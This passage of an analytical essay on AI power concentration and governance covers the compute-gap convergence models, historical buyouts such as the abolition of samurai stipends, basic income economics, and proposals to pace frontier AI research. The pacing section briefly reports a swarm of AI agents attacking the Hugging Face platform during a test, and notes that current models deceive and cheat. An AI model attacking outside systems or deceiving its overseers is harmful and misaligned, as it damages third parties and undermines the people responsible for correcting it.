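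American companies have also begun to use the substitutes. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees criticised American businesses for relying on Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The models appeal to companies because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The chairs consider this reliance a security risk that would take years to reverse. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and want the United States to develop its own open models.

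The chairs were arguing for a policy, and their examples do not show that Chinese models are as good as the best American ones. But a company that needs to answer customers' emails may be content with last year's best model. That weakens an American restriction, because the people it was supposed to make dependent on American suppliers can use Chinese models instead. American firms that do so are also defecting. The United States would have more control over AI if its firms bought only American models, but each firm saves money by using a cheaper one.

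### Do compute advantages shrink?

Even without copying, companies with small budgets might catch up because extra computing power brings less and less improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this argument with a simple model. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and they use a published estimate of how loss depends on computing power C:

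loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

Two developers start with $1,000 each. One keeps spending $1,000 on each new model, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better methods make each unit of computing 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective computing power therefore grows about fourfold a year and the large developer's about fourteenfold.

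On these figures, the difference in loss grows for a little over three years and peaks at about 0.20. By the tenth year, the large developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the small one. The difference has nevertheless fallen to about 0.09, because the large developer has made nearly all the improvement the formula allows while the small one is still catching up. Under an older estimate of how loss depends on computing power, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large differences a "governance window", in which governments can regulate a few companies before everyone has similar models.

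Their evidence from real models is mixed. On a test of general knowledge, the best models in a fixed price range came much closer to the best models overall, but when they compared models of a fixed size, the gap stayed the same or grew. They also doubt whether the argument applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data that other models produce, since these models are no longer just getting better at predicting human text. Much recent progress has come from this kind of training.

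*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that the conclusion depends on what people want from a model. It proves that the gap between the two developers eventually closes if a score has a maximum, such as 100 per cent on an exam. If the score has no maximum, the gap closes only when the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, an extremely slow rate.

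If one model gets 99 per cent of steps right and another gets 99.9 per cent, few users would notice the difference on single steps. But a long task fails if any step fails. The weaker model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while the stronger one has the same chance with about 693 steps, ten times as many.

This distinction helps predict which restrictions on AI will last. A cheap phone can beat the world chess champion, so nobody could now gain much from hoarding a chess program. Small developers will eventually build models good enough to help someone carry out a standard cyberattack, and a restriction can at most delay this. But in the direct contests that worried Leicht, such as cyberattacks and financial trading, a model that is only slightly better can keep winning. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips delay a rival's progress in abilities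 with a ceiling but can sustain a lasting gap in abilities without one.

The argument also depends on better methods continuing to spread from the leading companies to everyone else. If those companies keep their best discoveries secret, small developers catch up more slowly. Equally capable models do not give their owners equal power, because a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model. Fogelson and colleagues leave this difference for later work.

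### When a lead of months could be decisive

A short lead might matter much more if AI can do AI research. Suppose one company is six months ahead, and its new model makes its research four times as fast. By the time a rival builds an equivalent model, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The rival's research then speeds up too, so it remains six months behind by the calendar. But the gap between their capabilities is now four times as large, and it will grow again if each new model speeds up research further.

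In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when the leading AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. In past technological races, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. Bostrom reasoned that if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, one project would probably complete that change before any other began it. If the change took many years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. If it took months or a few years, either outcome was possible.

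The strongest reason for doubt is that engineers have to test new methods on chips, and a company whose AI proposes four times as many experiments may not have the computing power to run them. This would slow the leader, but it would slow a rival with fewer chips even more. The convergence that Gundlach and colleagues expect would also weaken, because the leader's discoveries would come from its own unreleased models, and outsiders could learn them only by stealing or rediscovering them.

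The leader would then have to turn its better software into power over other people before the rival caught up. It could do some things quickly, such as finding flaws in a rival's computer systems, but building factories or equipping an army takes years, unless AI greatly shortens that. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders were unwilling to start another war to protect their monopoly. A company six months ahead in AI would have much less time, and it would need its own government's help or the means to resist that government.

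## Can incumbents be bought out, and is a slower shift better?

Paying incumbents can also end their resistance. Japan's government tried this with the samurai after 1868. In less than ten years, it replaced the privileges of several hundred thousand families with government bonds. Most accepted the bonds, but some fought.

### The end of samurai privilege

The men who overthrew the Tokugawa shogunate in 1868 were mostly samurai, many from the lower ranks. They wanted a state strong enough to hold off the Western powers, and the old order was too expensive and too divided for that. They began with the lords, who surrendered their domains between 1869 and 1871. Each lord kept a tenth of his domain's revenue as private income, and the new government took over his debts. This was an attractive offer because many domains were close to bankruptcy.

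The ordinary samurai lost their legal privileges one at a time. Conscription ended their monopoly on fighting in 1873. In March 1876 the government banned everyone except soldiers, police and officials in ceremonial dress from wearing swords in public. The samurai also had hereditary stipends, which took up about a third of government spending, and farmers paid for most of that through the land tax. In December 1873 the government began to tax the stipends and offered to buy out the smaller ones for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds. Only a minority accepted, and in August 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory, on new terms.

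| Annual stipend | Bonds received, in years of stipend | Interest rate | Interest as a share of the old stipend | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¥1,000 or more | 5–7.5 | 5% | 25–38% | About 500 |
| ¥100–1,000 | 7.75–11 | 6% | 47–66% | About 15,000 |
| Under ¥100 | 11.5–14 | 7% | 81–98% | About 262,000 |
| Stipends of a kind that holders could buy and sell | 10 | 10% | 100% | About 35,000 |

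The bonds totaled about ¥174 million. The government promised to start repaying them in the sixth year, choosing by lot which to repay first, and to finish within thirty years.

The terms favoured people with small stipends, but a large share of a small income was still very little. The average holder of 7 per cent bonds had ¥415 worth, which paid ¥29 a year, perhaps a third of what a labourer in Tokyo earned. The few hundred people in the top band, mostly former lords, received about ¥60,000 each and could live on the interest. They also had a reason to trust the government to keep paying. A law of 1876 let bondholders use their bonds as capital for new banks, so a government that defaulted would have ruined its own banking system. Samurai who had found work as officials, policemen or teachers also had a stake in the new state.

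Other samurai had good reason to doubt that the new terms would last, because the government had already changed the terms twice and there was no parliament to hold it to them. A bond also could not replace a samurai's rank or his exclusive right to bear arms. The largest revolt began in 1877 in Satsuma, in the far south-west, under Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the revolution of 1868. Most holders of the 10 per cent bonds lived there, so the rebellion was strongest where the financial terms were best. This suggests many rebels were fighting more for status and local power than for income.

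About 30,000 men joined Saigō, and an army made up largely of conscripts defeated them in eight months. The war cost about ¥42 million, most of a year's revenue. The government printed money to help pay for it, and the price of rice roughly doubled by 1880. Bondholders were paid in full, but for several years their money bought about half as much, and many poorer samurai sold their bonds. The lords did better, receiving titles in 1884 and seats in an upper house from 1890. The buyout still left the government with far fewer samurai to fight.

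### When owners need customers

Owners of AI might pay off displaced workers for a more selfish reason, to keep them as customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) works out when they would. In his model, people buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each good has one owner with a cheap method of mass production, which needs a fixed number of skilled staff. These staff are the middle class who buy the luxuries. AI can do their work at almost no cost, so every owner would save on salaries, but the makers of luxuries would lose their customers.

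Suppose AI has replaced the skilled staff and every worker now earns £1,000 from unskilled work. Each good sells for £10, of which £5 is profit. The government taxes profits at a rate t and shares the money equally as a basic income. Each worker can then buy 1,000 / (10 − 5t) goods.

| Tax on profits | Goods each worker buys | Profit per sale after tax | Total profit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
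| None | 100 | £5.00 | £500 |
| One third | 120 | £3.33 | £400 |
| One half | 133 | £2.50 | £333 |

The maker of the 50th good sells to everyone at any tax rate, so it prefers no tax. The maker of the 120th good sells nothing without redistribution and does best with a tax of one third. The owners could instead block AI and keep skilled staff employed. Saint-Paul calls this post-Fordism, after Henry Ford's high wages.

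If one owner controls policy, that owner generally prefers AI with a basic income to a ban, because the necessary tax costs less than the salaries. Saint-Paul proved this for a simple version of the model and found no exceptions when he searched for them in a more complex one. The result holds only if the government can collect the tax. If it could collect no more than 20 per cent of profits, workers could buy only 111 goods, and the maker of the 120th would rather block AI.

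The outcome changes if owners compete by paying politicians. The policy with the highest total profit wins, which in the table is no tax. Makers of necessities outbid makers of luxuries, so AI goes ahead without a basic income and the mass market for luxuries disappears. But if public pressure makes a high tax unavoidable, the two groups change sides. Makers of necessities try to block AI to escape the tax, while makers of luxuries welcome AI.

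Saint-Paul adds that a ban might be easier to trust than a basic income. Owners can dodge a tax on profits, but under a ban they have to pay skilled workers or production stops. That would ease the commitment problem if owners found it harder to evade the ban than the tax.

The model probably overstates how much owners need a mass market. Saint-Paul assumes that owners are too few for their own spending to matter, but they might create much of the economy's demand by ordering data centres or rockets. Many large investors also hold shares in hundreds of companies, so they care more about total profit than about any one luxury maker. This would lead them to oppose redistribution even without lobbying.

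### Leaving people with something to bargain with

Drago and Laine look for remedies that depend less on the owners' goodwill. They want to "avert" AI catastrophes by strengthening society's defences, "diffuse" AI to ordinary people, and "democratise" institutions to make them more accountable to the public.

Stronger defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and epidemics come first because, as Leicht also argued, they would give governments less reason to keep AI in a few hands. Drago and Laine then want developers to favour tools that make workers more productive over tools that replace them. In the long run, they want AI that serves its individual user, and an economy in which everyone controls some of it.

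Control over useful AI gives people something they can withhold, which a pension does not. But Drago and Laine themselves say that a company will lose to its competitors if it keeps people in jobs a machine does better. Tools that help workers may therefore only delay their replacement, and the long-term plan depends on ordinary people getting control of valuable AI while they still have the votes and bargaining power to demand it.

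### What extra time could buy

Workers clearly benefit from a slower change. Suppose a profession will lose 40 per cent of its jobs and 3 per cent of its members retire each year. If the loss takes twenty years, employers can manage it by not replacing people who retire. If it takes five, only about 14 per cent will have retired, and employers will have to dismiss about a quarter of the original workforce. A slower change also gives governments time to design new taxes and schools time to change what they teach.

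In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies cited safety in asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wanted the world to have the ability to slow down, which it lacks, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They argued that no company or country could safely slow down alone.

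Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Amodei thought that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Present models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how to prevent it, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

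*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law in November that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the companies. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

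The effect of such a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose building the next model would take 180 days of work at the old pace.

| Wait before using the new model | Days to the next model if research becomes twice as fast | If it becomes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 18 |
| 14 days | 97 | 31 |
| 60 days | 120 | 72 |
| 90 days | 135 | 99 |

A 60-day wait adds a third to the development time in the first case and quadruples it in the second. The rule has an advantage over a fixed pause because it would slow AI research only a little if progress speeds up modestly, but sharply if that progress starts to run away.

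### What delay costs

Amodei also gives the best argument against delay. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million more deaths. But reducing the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. A year's delay that made AI that much safer would therefore save more lives than it lost, while one that made AI no safer would only add deaths.

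Delay can also prolong an injustice. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1834, it paid the owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing. It also eased the change for planters by making most of the people they had enslaved keep working for them as "apprentices" for up to six years. Protests helped to end this arrangement in 1838. With AI, the people who wait might include patients who cannot afford a specialist and small firms that cannot afford a lawyer.

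People who ask for a slower shift also have to use the extra time. Nicholas I held back Russian industry for much of his thirty-year reign, yet he left freeing the serfs to his successor.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his main argument, that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If compliance costs $10 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 50% for a start-up with $20 million. Sacks was particularly worried about the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

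Sacks had told the companies in September that they could instead simply agree not to build superintelligence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to their request for antitrust relief, which he thought would let them "form a cartel", and he preferred product liability to an approval process. He also told CBS News that the fears were becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

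Critics of big technology companies share some of his suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

The suspicion is reasonable, but Sacks's alternative has two weaknesses. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, so they might need the exemption he would refuse. Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Amodei fears that a hostile swarm of AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

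A law can deal with the fixed costs by exempting small developers. According to *Analyzing SB 27*, a bill introduced in California in December 2026 would apply its limits only to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and had trained at least one very large model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who wrote the analysis, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. But small models can also be dangerous, VandeHei and Allen note, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

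### Slowing everyone or only others

Two rules can delay a technology by the same number of days and have opposite effects on power. If a developer must wait 90 days before selling a new model but can use it in its own research right away, the public waits and the developer pulls further ahead. If the developer can sell the model right away but must wait 90 days to use it for research, the delay falls mostly on the developer. SB 27 includes a rule of the second kind, under which customers could use a new model for a set period before its maker could use it to automate its own frontier research. This is almost the reverse of the partner lists of 2026.

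Amodei's speed limit would slow research at every company it covers, including Anthropic. It would probably set the leading company back most, since the leader has the strongest model to use. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the capture charge. But Amodei also wrote in September that pacing should not sacrifice companies' "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and both essays support keeping export controls on China, which slow only a rival.

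Amodei's reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who shares that fear can consistently support both policies. But the Chinese government has little reason to accept a common speed limit that leaves it permanently behind, and without China the limit would slow only the countries that adopt it. The United States could give China a reason to agree by offering to relax some chip controls in return for inspections, but it would risk part of its lead.
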